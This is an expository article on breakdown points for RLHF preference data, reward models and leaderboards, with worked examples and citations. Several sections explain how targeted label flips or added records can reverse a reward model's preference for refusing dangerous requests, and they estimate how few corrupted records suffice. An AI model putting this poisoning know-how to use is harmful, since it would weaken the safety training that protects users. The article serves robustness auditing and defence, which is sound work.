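# Breakdown points for preference datasets, reward models and safety benchmarks

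## What a breakdown point is and how preference data are used

Developers train chat assistants partly on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A dataset may hold tens of thousands of these labels, and some are wrong because annotators misread, get tired, disagree about what "better" means or, occasionally, mislabel on purpose. The breakdown point of a conclusion that rests on such data is the smallest fraction of the records whose corruption would reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose that training on 10,000 comparisons produces a model that prefers refusing a dangerous request to complying with it. If 50 wrong labels would be enough to produce the opposite preference, the breakdown point is 0.5%, and a developer should trust the dataset far less than if it took 4,000 wrong labels, or 40%.

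The term comes from robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when part of the data is bad. Statisticians in that field mostly study means, medians and regression slopes, and their definition has to be adapted before it is useful for preference labels. Medicine has two related measures. The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result, and the fragility index is the number of patient outcomes that would have to change for a result to lose statistical significance.

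### From two answers to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The record is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It does not show how much better the preferred answer was.

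The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad\text{where the gap is } g=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so conclusions about a fitted model have to be about comparisons. For example, a refusal's score of 2.3 has meaning only relative to the score of another response, such as the compliant answer.

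A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a score. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, put in a layer that emits a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The simplest version is linear: $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and answer (4,096 of them for the model LLaMA 7B) and $\eta$ is a list of weights. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the two feature lists in record $i$, preferred minus rejected. The fit then maximises

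$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma(\eta^\top d_i),$$

which is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to feature differences. A *label flip* marks the other answer as preferred and leaves both texts alone. In the formula it replaces $d_i$ with $-d_i$ and does nothing else.

The reward model is usually a means to an end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, then fit a reward model to preference pairs, and then adjust the language model, or policy, $\pi$, to earn high reward without straying too far from the model they started with, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

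$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the distance between the two models, with weight $\tau$. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Conclusions about the reward model and about the final policy are therefore separate, and the number of bad labels that reverses one might not reverse the other.

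Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference. A developer can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-ratio and fit the language model directly. The records are unchanged, and a label flip still swaps the two answers.

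Some leaderboards also use the formula to rank whole models. They collect votes between anonymous models and fit one score per model. Dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

### The classical breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He already had a linear approximation for the effect of small changes in the data. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalls that he lacked an indication of how far from the clean data the approximation stayed useful, and that the simplest idea that came to him was the distance to the nearest point where the estimate becomes infinite.

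Hampel's definition is asymptotic: it concerns distances between probability distributions, with no sample size in it. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. In the notation of Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, slightly simplified, the breakdown point of an estimator $T$ on a sample $\mathbf{x}_n$ of $n$ values is

$$\varepsilon^*(T,\mathbf{x}_n)=\frac1n\min\Big\{k:\ \sup_{\mathbf{y}_{n,k}} D\big(T(\mathbf{x}_n),T(\mathbf{y}_{n,k})\big)=\infty\Big\}.$$

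Here $\mathbf{y}_{n,k}$ ranges over all samples that differ from the original in at most $k$ values, and $D$ measures the distance between two estimates. The breakdown point depends on the smallest $k$ for which replacing $k$ values with any values can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

The mean of the nine numbers 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 is 5, and so is the median, the fifth in order. Replacing the 9 with 9,000 raises the mean to 1,004. Because one bad value in nine can raise the mean without limit, the mean's classical breakdown point here is 1/9.

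The median stays at 5 through all this. An adversary with four replacements can move it furthest by replacing the four smallest numbers with enormous ones. The remaining clean values are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, so the median is now 9, however enormous the planted values are. With a fifth replacement, the median is itself a planted value, and the adversary can make it anything. The breakdown point is therefore 5/9, which matches the general formula $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ that *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives for the median. Davies and Gather show that no estimator of location that shifts along with the data can do better, because if half of the values have moved, the data don't show which half is original.

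Donoho and Huber also considered a version in which the adversary adds bad values and leaves the good ones in place. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses this version. For the nine numbers, the breakdown point is then 1/10 for the mean (one bad value among ten) and 9/18 for the median. The two versions rarely differ much for means and medians, but they differ a great deal for logistic regression.

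Hampel's linear approximation is the companion measure, the *influence function*. It gives the first-order change in a result when one record gets slightly more or less weight. For a statistic $T$, a data distribution $P$ and a value $z$,

$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\,\delta_z\big)-T(P)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_z$ puts all its weight on $z$. For the mean this is simply $z$ minus the mean, so in the example the value 9 has influence 4. The predicted effect of deleting it is a drop of $4/9\approx 0.44$. The true drop is 0.5, from 5 to 4.5. With larger deletions the approximation gets worse: take out 9, 7 and one 6 and it predicts a fall of 0.78, while the mean actually falls by 1.17. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such extrapolation tends to be very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. An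 influence function is cheap to compute, which is its attraction when the alternative is to retrain a model for every record. It is a local measure, though, and a reversal may lie outside its range.

### Where the classical definition fails for labels

The adversary in Donoho and Huber's definition can enter arbitrarily large values. A preference label has only two possible values, so if the texts stay as they are, the worst an adversary can do to a record is mark the wrong answer as preferred. In a linear reward model, flipping a label changes the gradient of the log-likelihood by exactly $-d_i$, whatever the current weights are. The change from a single flip is therefore never larger than the difference between two answers already in the dataset.

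A second problem is that the estimate becomes infinite at the wrong point. If 100 annotators compare the same two answers, a refusal and a compliant answer, and 60 prefer the refusal, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap between their scores is $\log(60/40)\approx 0.41$.

| Labels changed | Refusal : compliance | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 : 40 | +0.41 |
| 10, against the refusal | 50 : 50 | 0 |
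| 11, against the refusal | 49 : 51 | −0.04 |
| 60, against the refusal | 0 : 100 | −∞ |
| 40, in favour of the refusal | 100 : 0 | +∞ |

By the classical definition the breakdown point is 40/100, which the adversary reaches by making the vote unanimous for the side that was already winning. The conclusion "annotators prefer the refusal" still holds after that attack, but it fails after 10 flips the other way, which leave a tie and an estimate of exactly zero. An eleventh flip makes the estimate slightly negative. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) report in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that Christmann proved the general result in 1994. In logistic regression, the number of replacements that sends the estimate to infinity equals the number of records that prevent a perfect separation of the two labels. This number is the same for every sensible estimator,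 robust or not, so it cannot be used to distinguish good estimators from bad ones.

The influence function is fairly accurate in this example. The log-likelihood has curvature $100\times0.6\times0.4=24$ at the estimate, and each flip shifts its gradient by 1, so the first-order prediction is that each flip lowers the estimate by $1/24\approx0.042$. Dividing 0.41 by that gives 9.7, so ten flips should change the sign of the estimate. In fact, ten produce a tie and the eleventh changes the sign. This case is easy because the records are all alike and each flip has nearly the same effect. In classical robustness work, the influence function is less useful for labels. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) points out that the function is always bounded in the label, since a yes-or-no response can only be misclassified, and that boundedness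 alone is therefore little evidence of how much harm misclassification does.

An estimator can also have a high breakdown point without being useful. Davies and Gather note that in logistic regression the constant estimate zero has a breakdown point of 1. The equivalent for preference data would be a reward model that ignores the labels and gives every answer the same score. A less trivial estimator of theirs adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With $k$ explanatory variables and $n$ records, its breakdown point is $1-k/n$, provided the data are not degenerate. With ten variables and 10,000 records, its coefficients would therefore stay finite even if 99.9% of the data were corrupted, though nobody would trust them. Davies and Gather conclude that comparisons of breakdown points make sense only for estimators that transform along with the data, as the median does when every value shifts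 by the same amount. He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, is more permissive and recommends following "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition. For He, the breakdown point is in spirit the smallest share of contamination that makes a procedure useless, which for a classifier could mean doing no better than a random guess.

Croux and colleagues had already found a failure of that kind. They let an adversary add records to a logistic regression, with explanatory variables as extreme as the adversary likes but labels restricted to 0 and 1. The estimated slopes never go to infinity under this attack, but the adversary can drive them to zero with at most two added records per explanatory variable. The proof places two records far out along the axis of each variable, identical except that one has label 0 and the other label 1. Roughly speaking,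 any slope of noticeable size then makes some record so improbable that the fit is worse than giving every record a probability of one half, so the best fit is almost flat. For ten variables and 10,000 original records, the attack needs at most 20 records in 10,020, or 0.2%, compared with the 99.9% above. The two figures involve different estimators and different attacks, but they differ mostly because they count different outcomes as failures.

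Their numerical example uses a classic set of 39 observations on blood vessels in the skin, with two explanatory variables and fitted slopes of 5.2 and 4.6. Adding one mislabelled record far enough from the rest of the data pulls both slopes towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations can fall close to 50%. The usual regression output doesn't reveal the problem, because standard errors become very large when a slope goes to infinity but not when it shrinks to zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes how methods that discard variables with small coefficients may then drop a relevant variable after a few outliers have shrunk its coefficient.

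If a reward model's slopes are all zero, it assigns 50% to every pair of answers, so it has lost its preference even though no estimate has become extreme. The 0.2% figure does not apply to preference datasets, because the construction needs records with arbitrarily extreme features, and in a preference dataset a network computes the features from two actual texts. Flipping labels while leaving the texts unchanged is a weaker attack, but it is harder to detect. Croux and colleagues protect their regression by giving no weight to records with outlying features, but a flipped record has the same features as before, up to sign.

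### The breakdown point of a conclusion

When a result cannot go to infinity, one can define breakdown as the particular failure one cares about, as other fields have done. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) lists versions of the breakdown point for choosing the variables in a model and for clustering, where Hennig called the corresponding number the "dissolution point". Hampel himself wanted the breakdown point to be a flexible tool, with different definitions for different needs.

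Let $D$ be a dataset of $n$ records and let $C$ be a rule that returns 1 if the stated conclusion holds and 0 if it does not. For a reward model, $C$ includes the whole procedure: train on the data, score a fixed set of test prompts and answers (the *probe set*), and check, say, whether refusals score higher on average. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the datasets that the permitted kind of corruption can produce from $D$. Then

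$$\mathrm{BP}(C,D)=\min\Big\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \text{some } D'\in\mathcal{A}(D)\text{ differs from }D\text{ in }m\text{ records and }C(D')\neq C(D)\Big\}.$$

In the vote of 60 to 40, with label flips as the permitted corruption, the conclusion "a majority prefers the refusal" has a breakdown point of 10/100, because a tie already makes it false. The weaker conclusion "at least half prefer the refusal" is still true in a tie, so its breakdown point is 11/100. If no permitted corruption reverses the conclusion, the breakdown point does not exist, and the report should say that even corrupting all the data would not reverse it. The definition also assumes that $C$ is deterministic, so that the same data always lead to the same verdict. Neural network training also depends on random choices, so anyone who applies the definition to it has to fix those choices or average over them.

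For the same data and estimator, the breakdown point can vary widely with the conclusion. With the nine numbers, "the median is above 1" has a breakdown point of 5/9, since an adversary must replace five values to make it false. "The median is above 4" has a breakdown point of only 1/9, because four of the numbers are already 4 or less and replacing the 9 with a 0 adds a fifth. The breakdown point also depends on which corruptions are permitted. One unrestricted replacement can bring the mean down to 4, but the adversary needs two if the numbers are ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. Narrowing the set $\mathcal{A}(D)$ can raise a breakdown point but never lower it.

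Davies and Gather would count this dependence as a loss. They think the limit at infinity is essential to the simplicity of the classical definition, and that replacing it with a large finite number would spoil that simplicity. They are right that "the median has a breakdown point of one half" would no longer be a complete statement. That statement helps someone choose an estimator, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular dataset needs to know how close its conclusion is to reversing, which the classical figure doesn't show.

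Finding a breakdown point is also harder than defining it. Finding one set of $m$ records whose corruption reverses the conclusion proves an *upper bound* of $m/n$. Proving that the breakdown point is higher than $m/n$ requires ruling out every such set, and 10,000 records contain about $3\times10^{33}$ sets of ten. A proof that rules them all out is called a *certificate*.

Statisticians first developed this kind of definition for significance tests, which either reject the null hypothesis or do not. In *Test Resistance*, Ylvisaker (1977) defined a test's resistance to rejection and its resistance to acceptance, and proposed reporting them alongside significance levels, especially for large samples. For example, if 100,000 comparisons split 51,000 to 49,000, the result is more than six standard errors from an even split and is significant by any ordinary test. Yet correcting 1,001 wrong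 labels, about 1% of the total, would reverse the majority if all of them had favored the winning side. More data with the same split would shrink the p-value, but the percentage of labels needed to reverse the majority would stay about the same.

He, Simpson and Portnoy (1990) treated the two directions as functions. Their power breakdown function gives, for each possible true effect, the share of contamination that can make that effect look like no effect. Their level breakdown function gives the share that can make no effect look like an effect of a given size. Both functions are defined for populations. Zhang's *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996) defined breakdown for the observed sample, and *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) extends that definition to a broad class of tests. It defines the breakdown point as the smallest $m/n$ such that changing $m$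 of the $n$ observations flips the decision. The definition for preference data is the same, except that it restricts which changes are allowed. In Ke and Avella Medina's simulations, the breakdown point of a rejection is smallest when the true effect is near zero and rises as the effect grows.

Ke and Avella Medina also apply it to a small trial of calcium against high blood pressure, with 10 men on calcium and 11 on placebo. They compare the groups using Huber's estimate of location, a robust alternative to the mean that does not break down completely until half of a group's data are bad. On the original data, the one-sided test does not reject the hypothesis that calcium makes no difference. Changing one man's measurement can make it reject at the 5% level, but no single change can make it reject at the 0.1% level. They report the first result as 0.1 because they divide by the size of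 the smaller group. As a share of all 21 men, it is just under 0.05.

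## Choosing the conclusion and the kind of corruption

The analyst had to choose a denominator in the calcium trial, and preference data require several more choices. A breakdown point is well defined only once the analyst has specified the conclusion, what corruption can do to a record, who or what picks the records to corrupt, the denominator, and the training recipe.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs. In 400 of them the prompt is a dangerous request, and one answer refuses while the other complies. Annotators preferred the refusal in 300 of these pairs and the compliant answer in 100. The conclusion is that at least half of the 400 labels favour refusing. Flipping 100 refusal labels produces a tie, and one more flip gives compliance a majority of 201 to 199. The breakdown point is therefore 101 records, which is 1.01% of the dataset or 25.25% of the relevant pairs.

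### The conclusion

A vote among 400 labels is easy to analyse, but a developer usually cares about the model trained on all 10,000 pairs. The conclusion might then be the sign of a mean reward difference ("refusals score higher on average on this probe set"), a pass mark ("the reward model picks the safe answer in at least 90% of test cases") or a top rank on a leaderboard. Each has its own breakdown point, and the figure of 101 flips above does not apply to any of them.

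The label majority and the sign of the mean reward can disagree even on clean data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this for answers that agree with the user. It constructs preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, in which labellers almost always prefer the agreeing answer although agreeing answers have the lower average reward. A few answers with very low rewards are enough to cause such a disagreement. For example, suppose every compliant answer has reward 0, nine refusals in ten have reward 3, and the tenth has reward −40. A randomly chosen refusal then beats a compliant answer about 86% of the time, but the mean reward of refusals is −1.3. The majority vote for refusals would have a large breakdown point, but the conclusion that refusals have the higher mean reward would be false even without corruption.

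The same label changes can also affect two pass marks for one reward model very differently. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare answers from anonymous models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few interpretable features, and found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. Flipping the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's confidence interval.

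So at most 1,000 flips reverse the conclusion that this reward model does worse than guessing on safety, and the same flips leave a conclusion about its other abilities unchanged. These flips were corrections, but they still count because the definition includes any changed record. On the leaderboard that uses the votes, relabelling also moved 16 of 30 models by 50 points or more.

### What corruption can do to a record

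In the example, refusal leads by 200 votes. Flipping a refusal vote to compliance narrows the lead by two. Dropping a refusal vote or adding a compliance vote narrows it by one.

| Corruption | Records needed | Share of the whole dataset | Share of the relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels | 101 | 1.01% | 25.25% |
| Drop records | 201 | 2.01% | 50.25% |
| Add records | 201 | 1.97% of 10,201 | 33.4% of 601 |
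| Rewrite records | 101 | 1.01% | 25.25% |

Rewriting, in which the adversary may change the answers as well as the label, does no more damage than flipping here, because each record still counts as one vote. In a reward model it can do much more, because the adversary can write answers whose features have a large effect on the weights. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who inspects the data and then modifies up to a given fraction of the records in any way. Its defence needs an extra filtering step to handle changed features.

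The right kind of corruption to consider depends on the suspected problem. Dropping data points tests whether a slightly different sample would have given the same result, and flipping labels represents mislabelling. Adding data points suits a public leaderboard where anyone can vote, and rewriting them suits data from a supplier nobody has checked.

Changing a trained classifier's prediction can require relabelling far less than half as many training records as would have to be removed. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training records whose removal changes a single prediction, and proposed the size of that set as a measure of robustness. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set to relabel instead. On average, their method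 needed 67 relabelled records compared with 440 removed ones for loan defaults, 139 compared with 637 for film reviews, and 49 compared with 412 for hate speech.

Part of the reason is that removing a record the model already fits well changes little, while flipping it creates a large error that training then has to accommodate. The approximation may also contribute, because both methods extrapolate from the influence of single records. For the vote of 300 to 100, this extrapolation correctly predicts that 100 flips produce a tie. But it predicts that a tie takes 400 removals, when it actually takes 200 and there are only 300 refusal votes to remove.

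### The denominator

Both 1.01% of the whole dataset and 25.25% of the relevant pairs are correct, but a reader who sees only one figure may draw the wrong conclusion. If the relevant pairs are a share $s$ of the dataset and a share $q$ of their labels favour the majority, reversing the majority requires changing about $s(q-\tfrac12)$ of the whole dataset. This is at most $s/2$, even if the vote is unanimous. In the example the maximum is 2%, so a low percentage of the whole dataset mostly reflects how rare the topic is.

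Real datasets have similar ceilings. Movva and colleagues report that a feature distinguishing compliance with violent or illegal requests from refusal occurs in 9% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. By the same arithmetic, a vote on those pairs cannot have a flip breakdown point above 4.5% of the dataset.

When an attacker can put bad records wherever they do most harm, the natural denominator for the breakdown point is the whole dataset. For comparison with an error rate, the subset is more natural, because random errors are spread across all the records. If annotators get 5% of labels wrong at random, only about 20 of the 500 wrong labels fall among the 400 pairs that matter, well short of the 101 needed to change the conclusion.

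Deciding which pairs bear on a behaviour also takes judgement. In the LMArena data, the refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, whereas a language model asked to find explicit refusals marked 8.8% of rows. The same number of pairs could be nearly twice as large a percentage of the subset under the stricter definition, so the report should give the count and the inclusion rule alongside the percentage.

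### Chance, bias and the worst case

Let a share $q$ of the clean labels favour the refusal, and let each label flip independently with probability $p$. A label favours the refusal after corruption if it did so before and survived, or if it favoured compliance and flipped. The expected share is

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p=q(1-2p)+p,$$

and subtracting one half gives

$$q(1-2p)+p-\tfrac12=(1-2p)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

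Flipping labels at random with probability $p$ multiplies the majority's lead by $1-2p$, so the lead changes sign only when $p$ exceeds 50%. Random flips mostly cancel because some of them turn minority labels into majority labels. An adversary can flip only majority labels, so overturning a majority that holds a share $q$ of the subset takes only $q-\tfrac12$ of the subset, plus one record to break the tie.

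With $q=0.75$, random flips at a rate of 25.25% leave an expected split of about 250 to 150, whereas the same number of deliberately chosen flips reverses the vote. At a rate of 40%, the expected split is 220 to 180, and the probability of a reversal is still only about 2%. If 101 labels are flipped at random across the whole dataset of 10,000, only about four of them fall among the relevant pairs, and the vote ends up near 298 to 102.

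*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random in several preference datasets and found that reward models' performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Random flips at a rate of 30% shrink the preferred answer's lead in the labels to 40% of its size but don't reverse it, so with enough data accuracy should stay high. The experiment is good evidence about careless annotators but almost no evidence about deliberately chosen flips, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) describes as generally harder to handle. At a flip rate of 50% the labels carry no information, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) counts its runs at 10% and 30% as robustness tests and the one at 50% as an ablation, a test of what the labels contribute.

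Uniform random flipping is probably an optimistic assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models flips whose probability depends on the content of the pair. Suppose the guidelines are vague about dangerous requests, so annotators wrongly prefer the compliant answer in a third of the 300 pairs and never make the opposite mistake. The resulting 100 flips all go in the same direction and tie the vote. Honest annotators who share a misunderstanding can do about as much damage as an adversary, so a worst-case figure is relevant even when nobody is malicious.

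### Counting annotators

When annotators may share a misunderstanding, it can make sense to count corrupted annotators instead of corrupted labels. Suppose 20 annotators each labelled 20 of the 400 pairs. Reversing the vote requires changing 101 labels from refusal to compliance, so it takes at least six annotators, or 30% of them, and six are enough only if they gave at least 101 refusal labels between them. If every annotator chose refusal 15 times and compliance 5 times, one who switches to always choosing compliance changes 15 labels, and the reversal takes seven such annotators. One who misreads the instructions and always marks the worse answer changes 15 labels to compliance and 5 to refusal, a net change of 10, so the reversal takes eleven. If a single prolific annotator had supplied 101 of the refusal labels, one would be enough. A breakdown point counted in annotators therefore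 depends on how the labels were divided among them and what a bad annotator is assumed to do, so both need to be reported.

The breakdown point also depends heavily on how the method combines labellers' preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that learns a reward function for each labeller and then chooses a policy for the average. In one constructed case, a labeller exaggerates a preference along a feature that nobody cares about, and the resulting policy is almost as bad as a policy can be. One labeller is enough to do this however many others there are, compared with six out of twenty in the earlier example. This is a worst case with linear rewards, not a forecast for ordinary annotation.

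Knowing who supplied which label can also help the defender. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers data from many sources, a fraction $\epsilon$ of them malicious, with at least $k$ samples from each. When the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the best achievable error is of order $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$, so larger batches limit the damage malicious sources can do. Differences among the honest sources add to the error, though, and honest annotators do disagree about refusals.

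### The training recipe

Every flip counts the same in a vote, but in training its effect depends on the loss function and on any defence. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) compares several versions of DPO. In the standard version, a flipped pair keeps influencing the model even when the model gives its label a very low probability. In the paper's own version, Hölder-DPO, that influence fades to zero. The same 101 flips could reverse a conclusion under one loss and not under the other, so a dataset's breakdown point is incomplete without the loss function used in training.

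A defence can also change the result on clean data, from which a breakdown point is measured. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let an attacker flip any labels, up to $K$ in total. For the simplified, log-linear policies they study, a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, as in a linear reward model. The defender can therefore compute before training how much harm a flip in each pair could do, without knowing which labels are bad, and remove the $K$ pairs where it could do the most. Their bound on the remaining error has one term for the flipped labels that are not removed and another for the loss of clean data. With $K=101$ and no attack, the defence still removes 101 clean pairs. Anyone computing a breakdown point for the defended model therefore has to check first that the conclusion holds on clean data with the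 defence switched on.

An analyst also has to choose whether to keep the learning rate and number of epochs fixed or retune them for each corrupted dataset, as a developer might in practice. Either choice is defensible, but the two measure different things, and switching between them partway through an analysis makes the result uninterpretable.

### Upper bounds and certificates

The breakdown point for the vote is exactly 101 flips. A particular set of 101 flips reverses the result, which gives an upper bound. No set of 100 can reverse it, because each flip narrows the lead of 200 by at most two, and this certifies that the breakdown point is no lower. For anything more complicated than a vote, the upper bound and the certified lower bound are rarely equal.

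Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, give real examples from economics, where the operation is dropping records and the conclusion is the sign of one coefficient. One regression uses 3,895 records to test whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Existing search methods had found 110 records (2.8%) whose removal reverses the answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins's algorithm proves that any such set has at least 29 records (0.7%), so the breakdown point is somewhere between 29 and 110. In another regression, from a study of cash transfers with 4,543 records, the upper and lower bounds are both 5, so the breakdown point is exactly 5 records (0.11%).

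A thorough search that finds no smaller set is only weak evidence that the upper bound is the true breakdown point. Rubinstein and Hopkins built a regression whose sign survives the removal of any 158 records, then altered the data slightly so that very few removals reverse the sign. Two standard search methods did not detect the difference. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that ruling out small sets is a serious computational bottleneck for regressions with as few as three dimensions. Newer algorithms handle hundreds of dimensions, but *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) notes that it is still open whether their bounds stay tight in the most important case, when the regression is fragile.

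Retraining also has to confirm that changing a proposed set of records reverses the conclusion. Until then, the set is only a candidate for an upper bound. When Yang, Xu and Yu retrained their classifiers on the relabelled data, the prediction changed for 51% to 87% of the sets their method had proposed, depending on the dataset. A poisoning threshold comes from actual training runs, so it is an upper bound, but only for the kind of corruption and the training recipe in that experiment. An accurate report of the growth-figures result would read "between 0.7% and 2.8%, by removal", or "at most 2.8%" if only the search result were available.

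### Specifications that mislead

The way an author reports a figure often shows that it is not the breakdown point it appears to be.

- The author measured a decline and not a reversal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in HH-RLHF and fitted a curve to the reward margin, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The margin halved at 16.3% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. In the 300-to-100 vote, the Bradley-Terry gap halves at about 23%, yet its sign is safe in expectation up to 50%. The sign to look for is a phrase such as "half the signal" or "ED50" with no mention of a preference changing direction.

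- The corruption replaces labels with random ones, and the reader takes the rate for a flip rate. With two possible labels, a random replacement is wrong only half the time, so 50% random labels amount to 25% flips. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, where the conversion is only rough, and average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.843 on clean data to 0.757 with half the labels random. What gives this away is the far end of the scale. With every label random, accuracy was 0.532, close to guessing, whereas flipping every label would have taught the model the opposite preferences.

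- A percentage comes without a count. "Under 1% of the data" may be a handful of records or thousands, and it may be nearly all of the records on the topic. Look for the number of records and the size of the relevant subset.

- A failed attack becomes a claim of robustness. The wording is usually that a conclusion "withstood" some rate of corruption, with no proof and no account of how hard anyone searched. If the attacker picked records with a random seed, the experiment was a noise test.

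- The author chose the conclusion after seeing the results. With twenty possible probe sets and a free choice of pass mark, it is easy to find a combination that looks sturdy, or one that looks alarming. Suspect this when a threshold has no stated reason, or when the clean result lies only just on one side of it.

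## Rankings and benchmarks: finding the fewest records that reverse a result

Finding one set of records that reverses a conclusion gives an upper bound on the fewest needed, but there are far too many sets to try them all. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) offer a shortcut, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, which takes about as much computation as fitting the model twice. They built it for economics, and other researchers have since applied it to chatbot leaderboards.

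### Weight, sort, drop, refit

Give record $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if the analyst drops it. Let $\phi(w)$ be the number whose sign decides the conclusion, such as the gap between two models' scores, and suppose it is positive on the full data. Most fitting procedures also accept weights between 0 and 1, so $\phi$ has a derivative with respect to each weight, and to first order

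$$\phi(w)\approx\phi(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{n}(1-w_n)\,\psi_n,\qquad \psi_n=\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_n}\Big|_{w=\mathbf 1}.$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the influence of record $n$: the influence function at that record, divided by the number of records $N$. The formula treats the effect of dropping several records as the sum of their separate effects, which reduces the search to a sort:

1. Fit the model to all the data and compute every $\psi_n$.
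2. Sort the records by influence, largest first.
3. Go down the list until the influences add up to more than $\phi(\mathbf 1)$.
4. Drop those records, fit the model again, and check the sign.

If the sign has changed after step 4, the number of records in the set is an upper bound on the fewest that reverse the result, even if the approximation used to find the set was crude. The analyst learns very little if the sign hasn't changed.

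One of Broderick and colleagues' examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The influence scores predicted that dropping one particular household would raise the estimate to 0.40, and refitting without it gave 0.4. The original estimate was not significant, so its sign was already unreliable. But dropping 15 households, or 0.09% of the sample, gave a significant effect in the opposite direction, +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55.

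### Why more data need not help

For a share $\alpha$ of the records, the method predicts a reversal when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\psi}\le \hat T_\alpha .$$

The signal $\Delta$ is the distance $\phi$ has to move, which for a change of sign is $\phi(\mathbf 1)$. The noise $\hat\sigma_\psi$ is the root mean square of $N\psi_n$, so it measures the size of a typical record's influence, adjusted for sample size. The shape $\hat T_\alpha$ is the sum of the top $\alpha N$ influences, in units of the noise, divided by $N$. It varies much less across problems than the noise does. At $\alpha=1\%$, it is 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.1.

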